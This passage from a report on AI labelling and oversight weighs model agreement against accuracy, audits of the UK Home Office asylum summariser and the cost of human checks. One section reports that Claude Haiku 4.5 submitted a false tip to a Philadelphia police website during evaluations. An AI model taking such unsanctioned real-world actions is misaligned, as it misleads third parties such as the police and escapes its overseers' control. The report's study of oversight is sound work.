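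Agreement between different models can mislead in a similar way. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 extracts from maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the final human labels. The two human raters scored about 0.59 with each other before they resolved their disagreements, so the models were not obviously worse than a person. However, the models agreed with one another much more than their accuracy justified.

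Asking the opposite question can sometimes reveal, without human labels, that a model's consistent answers are unreliable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with people's. One model, Scout, gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time and contradictory answers to opposing statements about 21% of the time, both more often than people did. An organisation labelling letters could ask in one run whether the writer is satisfied and in another whether the writer is dissatisfied, then check the letters marked yes for both.

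### Changing the wording

A model's answer sometimes depends on how the prompt is worded. If the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded, it at least doesn't depend on one person's phrasing. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they needed, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt, and a small Llama model's ranged from 39% to 76%. These are small, old models, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording.

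Liu also had the models rate 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. This time the wording of the prompt hardly mattered. GPT-4o mini scored between 0.755 and 0.770 with every prompt on a measure of closeness to the right rating. But the models chose the correct category only about 30% of the time, and Liu calls the result "stubborn consistency". The phrase is a little strong, because the models were more consistent in how far off they were than in which category they chose. Any two prompts gave the same category only 46% to 71% of the time.

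When a majority vote over ten prompts decided each question label, GPT-4o mini's results matched 95% of the time, up from 71% with single prompts, and accuracy also improved. Liu warns that voting can also reinforce a wrong answer if the model is biased. Trying several wordings before a run is still worthwhile because widely varying results are a clear sign that the instructions are vague, but similar results are much weaker evidence that the answers are accurate.

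Getting the same answer after reordering the options doesn't show that the answer is right either. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) gave twelve models 1,700 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in eight different orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next chose the same answer every time on 46% of the questions, and about 18% of those answers were wrong. Depending on the model, 12% to 27% of all questions received the same wrong answer in all eight orders.

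### Right once and right every time

A model can also be able to answer a question but not do so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18 models with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passed a family only if it answered every variant correctly on every try.

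The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of families on average. One weaker model passed about 19% of families, although it solved nearly all the questions at least once in four tries. Such inconsistency is less common in ordinary work than on this exam, because the exam includes only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

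The 86% is higher than random errors would produce. Four tries at four variants makes 16 answers, and a model with a random 3% error rate would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The mistakes must therefore have been concentrated in certain families, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Running everything twice would catch some of these mistakes, but a model that repeatedly fails on the same picture can give the same wrong answer both times.

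A bulk run usually processes each item once, so the single-try figure better predicts how many mistakes it will contain. Consistency matters more for individual decisions. If two families in nearly identical circumstances apply for the same benefit, and the model recommends it for only one of them, the other has a reasonable complaint even if the model is right 97% of the time. The exam results also suggest that a prompt that works on a few examples may fail on slight variations of them.

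### Disagreement as a warning

Supporters of automated checks can use disagreement between models to find doubtful items without treating agreement as proof. This works well even when the models' errors are strongly correlated. In the first example, with independent errors, the two models disagree on 180 questions, and the first model is wrong on 90 of those. In the second example, they disagree on 80, and the first model is wrong on 40. In both cases, the first model is wrong on half the questions sent to a reviewer, compared with a tenth of questions chosen at random.

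Independent models would leave 10 of the first model's 100 mistakes among the agreed answers, which reviewers never see, and the correlated pair would leave 60. In both cases, reviewers find a mistake in half of what they read, so they can't tell from their results whether the models are independent or correlated.

Kohli's results show the same trade-off with nine models. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. On the other 681 pairs, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. If people reviewed every pair the judges disagreed on, they would see about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but they would have to read 68% of the batch.

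*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes agreement as weak evidence that an answer is correct, and disagreement as strong evidence that "something deserves a look". In the software migration it covers, the first faulty translation to pass the checks was discovered because the team tried a second model to save money and the two models disagreed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes having the second model read the first model's answer instead of writing its own, and measuring how improbable the words are under the second model. This takes little enough computation to do for every item.

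Not every disagreement is a mistake that a reviewer can fix. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, described in the last section, also found that models disagreed most on the texts where human labellers disagreed. For those texts, clarifying the labelling rule may be more useful than asking one more person.

Choosing judges that differ from one another also improves a panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges built on leading commercial models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark. The average correlation between those judges and judges built on open-weight models was only 0.07. Two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes at the first correlation and nearly 1.9 at the second. Low correlation isn't enough by itself, because a judge that answered at random would also have uncorrelated errors but contribute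 nothing.

Li and colleagues looked for panels of models that were both accurate and varied. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The best swaps raised the vote's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the small gain in accuracy may be luck. An organisation using this method would need human labels from its own task.

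### Checking the answers on which models agree

When several models, runs or prompts agree, an organisation learns that the answer doesn't depend on which one it used. To find out whether the answer is right, the organisation has to check it against something else, such as the source document, an official record or a careful human label.

Sometimes the models can compare an answer with a reference themselves. In *JuryProbe* (2026), three model judges all accepted the false claim that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on 14 July 2013. When they saw a reference that gave the date as 12 July, all three rejected the claim. Without the reference, a system that sent only disagreements to people would have let the mistake through, and a fourth judge might well have accepted it too.

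Outside evidence doesn't always work so well. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight answers matched on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical tests, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers in one comparison. Showing it evidence retrieved against its answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. That is a useful signal, but it left at least 73% of the wrong answers in place.

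Some answers that models agree on are correct but marked wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models had agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, but the automatic marking had failed to recognise their format. In one of the genuine errors, all four models gave an energy per mole when the official answer was per gram.

The most dependable method is for people to check a random sample of the agreed answers, which is an elusion test applied to the items that a second model has cleared. In the two-model example, a sample of 300 agreed answers would contain about four mistakes if the models' errors were independent and about 20 if they were wrong together on 60 questions, so auditors could usually tell the two cases apart even with a sample this modest. If they find 20, they can look for a common cause, such as a misleading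 sentence in a prompt that both models received.

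## Do organisations carry out the checks that replace review?

Random audits, confidence thresholds and second models help only if somebody draws the sample, reads it and acts on the results. Few organisations have to publish their checks, so it is hard to find out whether they do this. The Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews is a partial exception. The department has volunteered little about how it checks the live tool, but Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* draws on eleven parliamentary questions, two ministers' letters and six replies to freedom of information requests, which together give enough detail to assess the audit.

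### A pilot in which specialists checked everything

The Home Office tried the summariser in two decision-making units between May and October 2024. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it. They removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. With the remaining summaries, caseworkers took 23 minutes (32%) less than a comparison group to get through interview transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

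The pilot therefore tested the summariser together with a review of each summary. The 23-minute figure excludes the specialists' time. A specialist who read each transcript as closely as the caseworkers did would have spent about twice the time the tool saved.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that about the same share were sound in both groups. None of the faults seemed to come from the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that passed the specialists' check, but caseworkers never saw the ones that failed, so the pilot can't show how caseworkers would have handled those summaries.

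The evaluation was also small. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, in units that took part because they were available. Of the 26 users who answered the survey, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news service Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. They presumably saw only summaries that the specialists had approved, in which case the specialists either missed some mistakes or let minor ones through.

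The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, then monitoring its accuracy continuously in the early stages.

### The rollout

The summariser went live for all asylum caseworkers on 27 April 2026. A few days earlier, an MP had asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching them. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, replied that caseworkers had to read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks covered whether they had considered every document (republished in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). He described no step that would stop a bad summary. Caseworkers could already use the tool, but the arrangements for evaluating it and collecting feedback were still "being set out".

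Specialists had checked 203 of the summaries since the rollout, according to a freedom of information reply described in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). They passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unaccounted for.

The 19 were probably summaries that a specialist had flagged for a second opinion but not failed. Any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review. The 45 failures and these 19 make 64, and 56 had been through the second review, so eight may still have been waiting. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Of the 56, 30 failed again.

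The failure rate therefore depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Summaries | Share of 203 | 95% range, if the sample was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% | 10% to 20% |
| Failed the first check | 45 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Did not pass the first check | 64 | 32% | 25% to 38% |

The 15% figure may be too low, even though two specialists agreed on each failure. The second review covered only summaries that had failed or been flagged, so it could reverse failures but not passes. If a second specialist had also reviewed the 139 passes and failed a tenth of them, the number of failures would have risen by 14 to 44, close to the first figure.

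The second review also suggests that the specialists were unsure where to draw the line. Of the 56 summaries, 26 did not fail the second time. On the simplest reading, all 45 failures had a second review, so at most 11 of the 56 had only been flagged, and the first specialist had failed at least 15 of the 26. Reviewers who disagree this often need clearer rules before anyone can conclude much from the difference between 15% and 22%.

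### Where the 0.3% comes from

Open Rights Group's most quoted figure is that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Nobody outside the Home Office knows how many summaries were produced in those months. The group multiplied the department's average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000 cases.

This total is probably too high. The tool went live at the end of April, so the period was closer to three months than four, which lowers the total to about 55,000. Some of the cases the department handled each month may also have had no new interview to summarise. If the tool produced only 15,000 summaries, the specialists checked 1.4% of them.

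Sampling 0.3% of the batch isn't a flaw in itself, since the size of a batch hardly affects the precision of a random sample. But the total affects how many people had a bad summary on their file. At a failure rate of 22%, about 3,300 people out of 15,000 would have had one, or about 15,000 out of 70,000. The Home Office could settle this by publishing a count.

### Problems with the audit

A more serious weakness is that nobody has published how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. Open Rights Group calls the method "dip sampling", which usually means checking some files without giving every file a known chance of selection. Suppose a fifth of interviews are complicated and half of their summaries fail, while a tenth of the other summaries fail. The true failure rate is 18%. If half the summaries the specialists picked came from complicated interviews, they would report 30%, and if none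 did, they would report 10%. The range of 17% to 28% is valid only if the summaries were chosen at random.

Omissions are another problem. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, but according to the Home Office's description of the form, a summary fails only if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores two or below for consistency with the facts. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, can't fail it. A specialist might judge a summary useless for orientation if it didn't mention the applicant's torture, but it could pass if it described everything else clearly and accurately. The barristers in the legal opinion worried most about this kind of mistake.

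The different criteria also make the live results harder to compare with the pilot's. Open Rights Group points out that 22% and 15% are both well above the pilot's 9%. But in the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary, and the evaluation doesn't mention usefulness as a test. The live form is more lenient about omissions and may be stricter in other ways. The higher figures could mean that the tool got worse, the interviews got harder, or the specialists applied a different standard. Scoring 100 of the pilot summaries on the new form would help to tell these explanations apart.

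The published figures also don't show whether anybody withdrew a failed summary, warned the caseworker or looked again at a decision that had already gone out. In the pilot, failed summaries never reached a caseworker. An audit after the decision can still improve the tool, but it doesn't help the applicant unless somebody reopens the file.

There is also no sign of a failure rate at which the Home Office would pause the tool. It could have used the pilot's 9% failure rate as a limit. If that were the true rate, 203 checks would produce about 18 failures on average, and 28 or more less than 2% of the time. The 45 failures at the first check would have triggered a rule to pause at 28, and so would the 30 that failed twice.

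Open Rights Group overstates its case in places. In its summary, the group says both that specialists checked some of the summaries and that there is "no quality assurance" for them. It also argues that the tools have not delivered the promised efficiency. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's finding that monthly asylum decisions since April had fallen by about 42% compared with the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. These figures are weak evidence about the tools, because the backlog had also shrunk and staffing may have changed.

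A better audit would use little of the time the tool saves. Checking 300 randomly chosen summaries against their transcripts, at an hour each, would take 300 hours. If the tool saves 23 minutes on each of 15,000 summaries, it saves 5,750 hours, so the audit would use about 5% of that. If there were more summaries, the same audit would take a smaller share.

### Reports from caseworkers

The Home Office also has an inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries. It received seven reports in four months. Even if there were only 15,000 summaries and 15% were bad, that would be seven reports for more than 2,000 bad summaries.

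Illingworth reasonably treats the seven reports as evidence about the inbox rather than the tool, since voluntary reporting always misses a lot. Caseworkers might notice a mistake and use the transcript instead of the summary, which would do no harm, or they might not notice it. The audit results and the inbox together can't reveal which happened, but they do show that an organisation shouldn't take few reports as a sign that its tool is working.

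Checks can also lapse. In April 2026 Norris said specialists were still testing the Home Office's country-information tool, nine months after its full rollout. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

### The department's defence

The Home Office's main answer is still that caseworkers must read all the evidence, so a bad summary shouldn't matter much. It told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", that it regularly monitors their performance and that it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

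If caseworkers read every transcript in full, a poor summary mostly just wastes their time. But the department measured the tool's benefit as time saved on reviewing transcripts. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, since a summary can also make a full reading quicker. Still, without a check, the department can't count all 23 minutes as a benefit and assume that none of the saving came from caseworkers skipping parts of the transcript.

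The routine quality checks that Norris mentioned are supposed to establish whether caseworkers considered all the evidence. Turley later confirmed that the checks don't assess the summary itself. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that they were in poor condition before the summariser was introduced. John Tuckett is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose office monitors the Home Office's asylum work. His inspectors gathered their evidence between June and December 2025.

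The Home Office wanted at least 75% of asylum decisions to reach one of its top two quality scores. Inspectors calculated that 54% did so in the year to October 2025. The department's own figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the specialists who assess quality, but in some units they weren't doing so. Where senior caseworkers did check, they found only 38% of the assessments of decisions satisfactory.

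In a separate exercise, a Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 didn't contain enough evidence to support a decision. Tuckett warns that the exercise was limited, but it shows that someone can read a file without considering it properly, and that mistakes in an applicant's favour can also go unnoticed.

Caseworkers were also short of time and experience. The department raised their productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality targets. About 84% of the caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey thought senior managers put quantity ahead of quality. Between April 2024 and May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job.

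The summariser did not cause these problems, and a tired caseworker with a 50-page transcript might well do better with a summary. But the tool's safety is meant to depend on these caseworkers reading carefully. Tuckett sent his report to the Home Secretary on 5 March 2026, more than seven weeks before the summariser went live.

Tuckett also found it hard to establish who was responsible for quality. Several teams had a part in it, and staff didn't know who was in charge overall or accountable in their own unit. He suggested appointing a senior civil servant to lead on quality. An audit needs such a leader because a specialist who finds 45 bad summaries usually doesn't have the authority to switch off the tool.

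Tuckett's office has not committed to inspecting the summariser. It told WIRED that it was aware of concerns about the tools but couldn't confirm what it was considering until it published its annual priorities. Open Rights Group says that the inspector has asked it for more information. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Its own evaluation recommended continuous monitoring for that stage, although it didn't say that outsiders should do it.

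The results so far may soon be out of date. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. WIRED says the tools are built on GPT-4, while Open Rights Group says they use GPT-4o, a later version. If the retirement includes the version the Home Office uses, the department will have to switch to a new model, and the 203 checks will be little guide to how well the new model works.

### What applicants and outsiders can see

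An applicant can correct the record of their asylum interview but can't see the summary of it. Turley wrote in August that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. In an earlier answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said that the department doesn't give applicants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. This policy rules out the barristers' suggestion of letting applicants check their own summaries.

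Outside experts can't do much checking either. The Home Office has not published the prompt and has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service and the schools inspectorate have registered their summarising tools. The Home Office says development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

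The law gives outsiders limited help in obtaining this information. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the department could withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilot. The decision, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), relied on exemptions for developing government policy and for information received in confidence. The Commissioner is now investigating a separate refusal to release information about how staff use the tools and what training they had.

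### Consult

The UK government has been more open about Consult, its own AI team's tool for sorting written answers to public consultations. The model suggests themes, officials revise the list, and the model then matches each answer to the themes that fit it. Consult was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Because it was the first time, officials also went through every response, and the government published a comparison in May 2025. Officials and the model disagreed about some answers, but this hardly affected which themes were most common.

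This was a reasonable test, since the tool's main purpose was to show which views were common. However, the team that built the tool also evaluated it, and if officials saw the model's labels before choosing their own, automation bias could have increased their agreement with the model. A ranking of themes is also a poor test of whether the tool finds an important point that only one person raised, such as a legal flaw in the proposal.

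In both Consult's first run and the asylum pilot, people checked every output while the numbers were small. That is easier than deciding what to keep checking once the tool is handling far more than anybody could read.

### American grants and contracts

The American reviews described at the start of the report skipped that stage. There is no public evidence that anyone measured the models' error rates before officials used their answers to help choose which humanities grants and veterans' contracts to cancel.

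Even a small audit would probably have found serious problems. If Lavingia's tool was run on all 76,000 of the department's contracts, a random sample of 300 would have included about four that it wrongly valued at $34 million. The chance of the sample including none would have been just over 1%. At an hour per contract, two people could have checked the sample in the month available.

Instead, outsiders checked the tool after it had been used. ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to experts on AI and government procurement, who found the faults in the prompt. Lavingia told its reporters that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and "do what it says". He had expected people to review the results, so catching errors depended entirely on reviewers who, as far as anyone knows, had no estimate of how often the tool was wrong.

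The courts checked the cancellation of the humanities grants. In July 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to members of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, because the cancellations probably violated their right to free speech. In 2026 a judge ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional. A more accurate model would not have solved that problem. If the government may not cancel grants because of the views they express, a model that identifies those views correctly only makes it easier to break that rule. An audit can show whether a model follows its instructions, but someone must separately check whether the instructions are lawful.

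### A false tip to the police

The fourth case involves an action instead of a label or a summary. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

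A random audit would almost certainly have missed one false tip among thousands of test runs, and even if an auditor had found it, the police would already have received it. An exact check, such as a rule that stops a model from submitting any form on a website outside the test, would have worked much better. Anthropic took a similar approach when it responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

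### Comparing the four

| | Asylum summaries | Consult's first live use | US grants and contracts | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people checked | 203 summaries, chosen by an unpublished method | Every response | Individual cancellations, according to officials, with no known audit of the model | Nothing that caught the tip for two months |
| Published results | 9% failed in the pilot; live results came out on request | Comparison with officials' labels | None from the government | An account of the incidents |
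| Who was responsible | The Home Office, but with unclear responsibility for quality | The government's AI team for the tool, officials for the themes | DOGE staff ran the models and agencies issued the cancellations | Anthropic |
| Rule for stopping | None published | Little need for one while people checked everything | None known; a court intervened over the grants | Internet access suspended afterwards |
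| Notice to those affected | Applicants not told | Public announcement | Cancellation notices; the AI's role emerged later | Police told after about two months |

Consult did best of the four cases, but it was also the easiest case. Misfiling a consultation response under the wrong theme rarely harms the person who wrote it, and the government had good news to announce. Errors in the asylum summaries and the American reviews could do much more harm, and most of what the public knows about both came from people who had to ask, sue or obtain documents. Four cases are too few to show that organisations check less when errors could do more harm, especially because journalists and campaigners look hardest at the cases that go wrong.

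A promise to monitor a tool commits an organisation to little. The Home Office can truthfully say that it monitors the summariser, because specialists checked 203 summaries. It would have committed itself to much more by stating beforehand how the specialists would choose the summaries, how many failures would be too many, and which official would then have to switch the tool off.

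## When does good average accuracy justify skipping review?

How many failures an organisation can accept depends on what a failure does when nobody notices it. A 2% error rate can be harmless in one run and intolerable in another. Errors matter least when the outputs only train another program, more when the model discards items that nobody will look at again, and most when each output is a decision about a person.

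### Training a classifier

An organisation with millions of texts to sort often has a large model label a few thousand of them, then trains a smaller, cheaper program called a classifier to imitate the labels. Nobody acts on the training labels, and the classifier can average out random mistakes. Suppose careful people would call 80% of comments with a certain phrase hostile, and the model reverses a random 20% of the labels. Most of those comments, about 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), will still be labelled hostile, so with enough examples the classifier will learn to flag the phrase.

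Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested this on the task of detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained four classifiers twice, once on 3,800 labels from crowdworkers and once on GPT-5.2's labels for the same comments. They scored the classifiers by F1, which counts both missed items and false alarms and has a maximum of 100 points. GPT-5.2's labels improved one classifier by 3.4 points and left the other three within half a point of the human-trained versions. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did slightly worse than human ones.

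Model labels are also cheap enough to buy in quantity. About 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28, while the 3,800 human labels cost $316. When trained on the larger set, three of the four classifiers scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher than their human-trained versions, and the fourth scored 2.2 points lower.

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with labels from the model Llama 3.3 for training classifiers to find tweets with concrete information about a cyber threat. With 1,497 labels from each source, all four classifiers scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on the human labels. Using 11,451 model labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

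The quality of the human labels probably explains much of the difference, since a model can replace casual labellers more easily than careful experts. A single crowdworker labelled each TikTok training comment, and people often disagreed on that task. Two security specialists labelled each tweet, and the researchers kept only the tweets on which both agreed. Llama 3.3 is also a much older model than GPT-5.2, which may explain part of the difference.

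The tweet results look better for the model when missed tweets and false alarms are counted separately. On average, the four classifiers found 93.6% of the relevant tweets whether they were trained on the full set of model labels or on human labels. Those trained on model labels scored lower because about 8% of the tweets they flagged were false alarms, compared with 4% for those trained on human labels. Kurniawan and colleagues argue that missing a real threat is usually worse than raising a false alarm, and a security team that agrees would lose very little by using the model's labels.

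Systematic errors don't average out, though, and the classifier learns them. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. This barely affected the overall scores, because few comments were about border control. But a platform that used the classifier to remove comments would be making individual decisions, and many of the mistakes would affect people who wrote about border policy.

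Sending moderators the comments a classifier is unsure about would help less than expected, because classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Hakimi and colleagues say people should review flagged comments and warn against using their work to filter political speech without supervision.

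### Screening

A model that screens documents does more harm by discarding a relevant one, which nobody will then see, than by keeping an irrelevant one, which wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. The useful measure is therefore recall, which medical researchers usually call sensitivity.

Some of the best evidence comes from tests of AI screening for systematic reviews of medical research. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues published tests of prompts for this task in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Their best prompt for abstracts found an average of 97.7% of the relevant studies and discarded 85.2% of the irrelevant ones. In the review where it performed worst, it found 86.7% of the relevant studies. A simple prompt found only about half of them.

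In a second 2025 paper, Cao's group reported that a system called otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. That human figure is low compared with the results of a randomised trial published in 2020, in which Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues found that single reviewers caught about 87% of relevant abstracts and pairs caught about 97%. Whether a model beats people at screening therefore depends a good deal on which reviewers it is compared with.

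Suppose a search finds 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. At Cao's average figures, the model keeps about 98 relevant abstracts and about 1,465 irrelevant ones. People then read fewer than 1,600 abstracts instead of 10,000, and the review loses about two relevant studies, about as many as it would lose with a good pair of human reviewers.

An elusion test would provide little evidence for this, since a random sample of 1,500 discards would include one of the two lost studies only about a third of the time. Researchers can learn more by running the model on studies they already know are relevant. If they test it on about 60 and it keeps them all, they can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above 95% for studies like those. Anyone updating an old review already has a list of relevant studies, but if the published review was in the model's training data, the model may do better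 on those studies than on new ones.

Losing two studies at random would rarely change a review's conclusion, but losing two large trials that found no benefit could. In 2025 Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews of health research, issued a joint position statement on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The statement allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. They remain responsible for the result, must keep people overseeing the process, and must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement. The statement doesn't set a minimum sensitivity.

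Screening outside medicine often gets weaker checks. Hakimi and colleagues used a model to discard about 252,000 TikTok comments that did not seem to concern immigration. GPT-5.2 then checked 500 of the discards and found no mistakes. Even if GPT-5.2 was right about all 500, by the rule of three up to roughly 1,500 relevant comments could be among the discards, compared with 26,000 that the model kept. They acknowledge that a human check would have been stronger.

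Instructions can also make the worse kind of mistake more likely. The prompt for the cybersecurity tweets told the model to mark a tweet irrelevant when uncertain, although the researchers considered missed threats the more serious mistake. A screening prompt should usually tell the model to keep doubtful items.

### Decisions about people

Suppose a model decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 98% right, while officials would have got 95% right. The model makes 200 mistakes instead of 500, which is a strong reason to use it. But its higher accuracy doesn't help the 200 people who got wrong decisions, some of whom would have got the right one from an official. They can accept that the model is better on average and still reasonably ask for somebody to find and correct their mistaken decision.

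Not everyone faces the average risk, either. In the TikTok study, agreement between human and model labels ranged from 37% to 96% depending on the topic. A good overall score is little reassurance to someone whose circumstances resemble the topics with the lowest agreement.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule covers many ordinary cases. A person should check an output when:

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

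The loss is the damage from an uncorrected mistake. Suppose each check costs £2, 2% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. Checking 1,000 outputs costs £2,000 and catches 12 of the 20 mistakes, or one for every £167. Checking therefore pays if the average loss is more than £167. The table gives the break-even loss for other error rates.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | If reviewers catch 60% | If reviewers catch 20% |
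|---|---|---|
| 20% | £17 | £50 |
| 5% | £67 | £200 |
| 2% | £167 | £500 |
| 0.5% | £667 | £2,000 |
| 0.1% | £3,333 | £10,000 |

An organisation can apply the rule separately to different groups of outputs in the same run. If a mistake costs £50, a £2 check pays only where more than 6.7% of outputs are wrong. Reviewing everything would waste money at an average error rate of 2%, but reviewing only the outputs flagged by an automated check would be well worth the cost if 20% of them were wrong.

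The break-even loss per mistake rises sharply if reviewers also spoil correct outputs. If they wrongly change 1% of the good outputs, and each new mistake costs as much as an old one, 1,000 checks catch 12 mistakes but create about 10. The £2,000 spent on review then removes a net 2.2 mistakes, so the break-even loss rises from £167 to about £900.

The rule also undervalues random audits, because it counts only the benefit of catching the mistake on each item checked. Suppose 100,000 outputs have a 2% error rate and each mistake costs £50, for a total of £100,000. If a faulty instruction causes a quarter of the mistakes, correcting it saves £25,000. Even at £20 a check, an audit of 300 outputs would cost £6,000, far less than the saving if it exposed the fault.

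### What the rule leaves out

The organisation pays for the check, but somebody else often suffers the loss. A department that counts only its own costs will skip a £2 check that would have saved applicants £10 on average. An insurer may even gain when it wrongly refuses a claim. The loss in the formula has to include the harm to the person affected, which the organisation has an incentive to leave out.

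Averages can hide very unequal losses. If 90 mistakes cost £10 each and ten cost £910 each, the average is £100, and under the rule a £2 check would not be worthwhile at the error and catch rates above. But the ten expensive mistakes would each justify checking if the organisation could tell in advance which cases risked them. Losing £100 also does more harm to someone who needs it for rent than to someone with savings.

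Some losses, such as being sent back to a country where you face torture, have no sensible price, but the rule can still give a rough answer. Suppose an hour-long check costs £40 and catches 60% of mistakes, and somebody sets the loss at £1 million, which is surely too low. Checking would be worth the cost even if only one decision in 15,000 were wrong. The exact price hardly matters, because an audit of the model is unlikely to be good enough to rule out an error rate that small.

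The formula also counts only mistakes, so it leaves out legal rights to human involvement and what an institution owes people it correctly refuses.

### Letting software approve and people refuse

An organisation that can't afford to check everything can reduce the harm from mistakes, for example by letting the model grant requests but not refuse them. Suppose the model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applications for a £300 payment, and 2% of those approvals are wrong. The mistakes cost £42,000. If a proper check cost £10, checking all 7,000 would cost £70,000 and still miss some mistakes. Officials decide the other 3,000 applications, so no one is refused unless a person has considered their case.

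Having officials review only the files the model does not approve could fail if they assume the model would have refused every one. Mixing in a random sample of files the model would have approved makes that assumption less reliable and lets officials audit the approvals. Applicants whose files go to officials will also wait longer, which is unfair if the model sends some groups to review more often for no good reason.

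Approvals can also do harm. A wrongly approved loan can ruin the borrower, and a wrongly approved medicine can injure the patient. People should review whichever answer, approval or denial, does more harm when it is wrong.

Delaying an action or making it easy to undo can also reduce the damage. A platform can hide a post before deleting it, and a benefits office can give a month's notice before stopping a payment. Suppose a wrong decision costs someone £500 if it stands but £50 if the office reverses it quickly. If the office reverses 80% of its wrong decisions, the average loss is £140, which is below the £167 break-even point in the earlier example. If it reverses only 10%, the average loss is £455. The case for skipping review therefore depends largely on whether people appeal.

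### Do appeals catch the mistakes?

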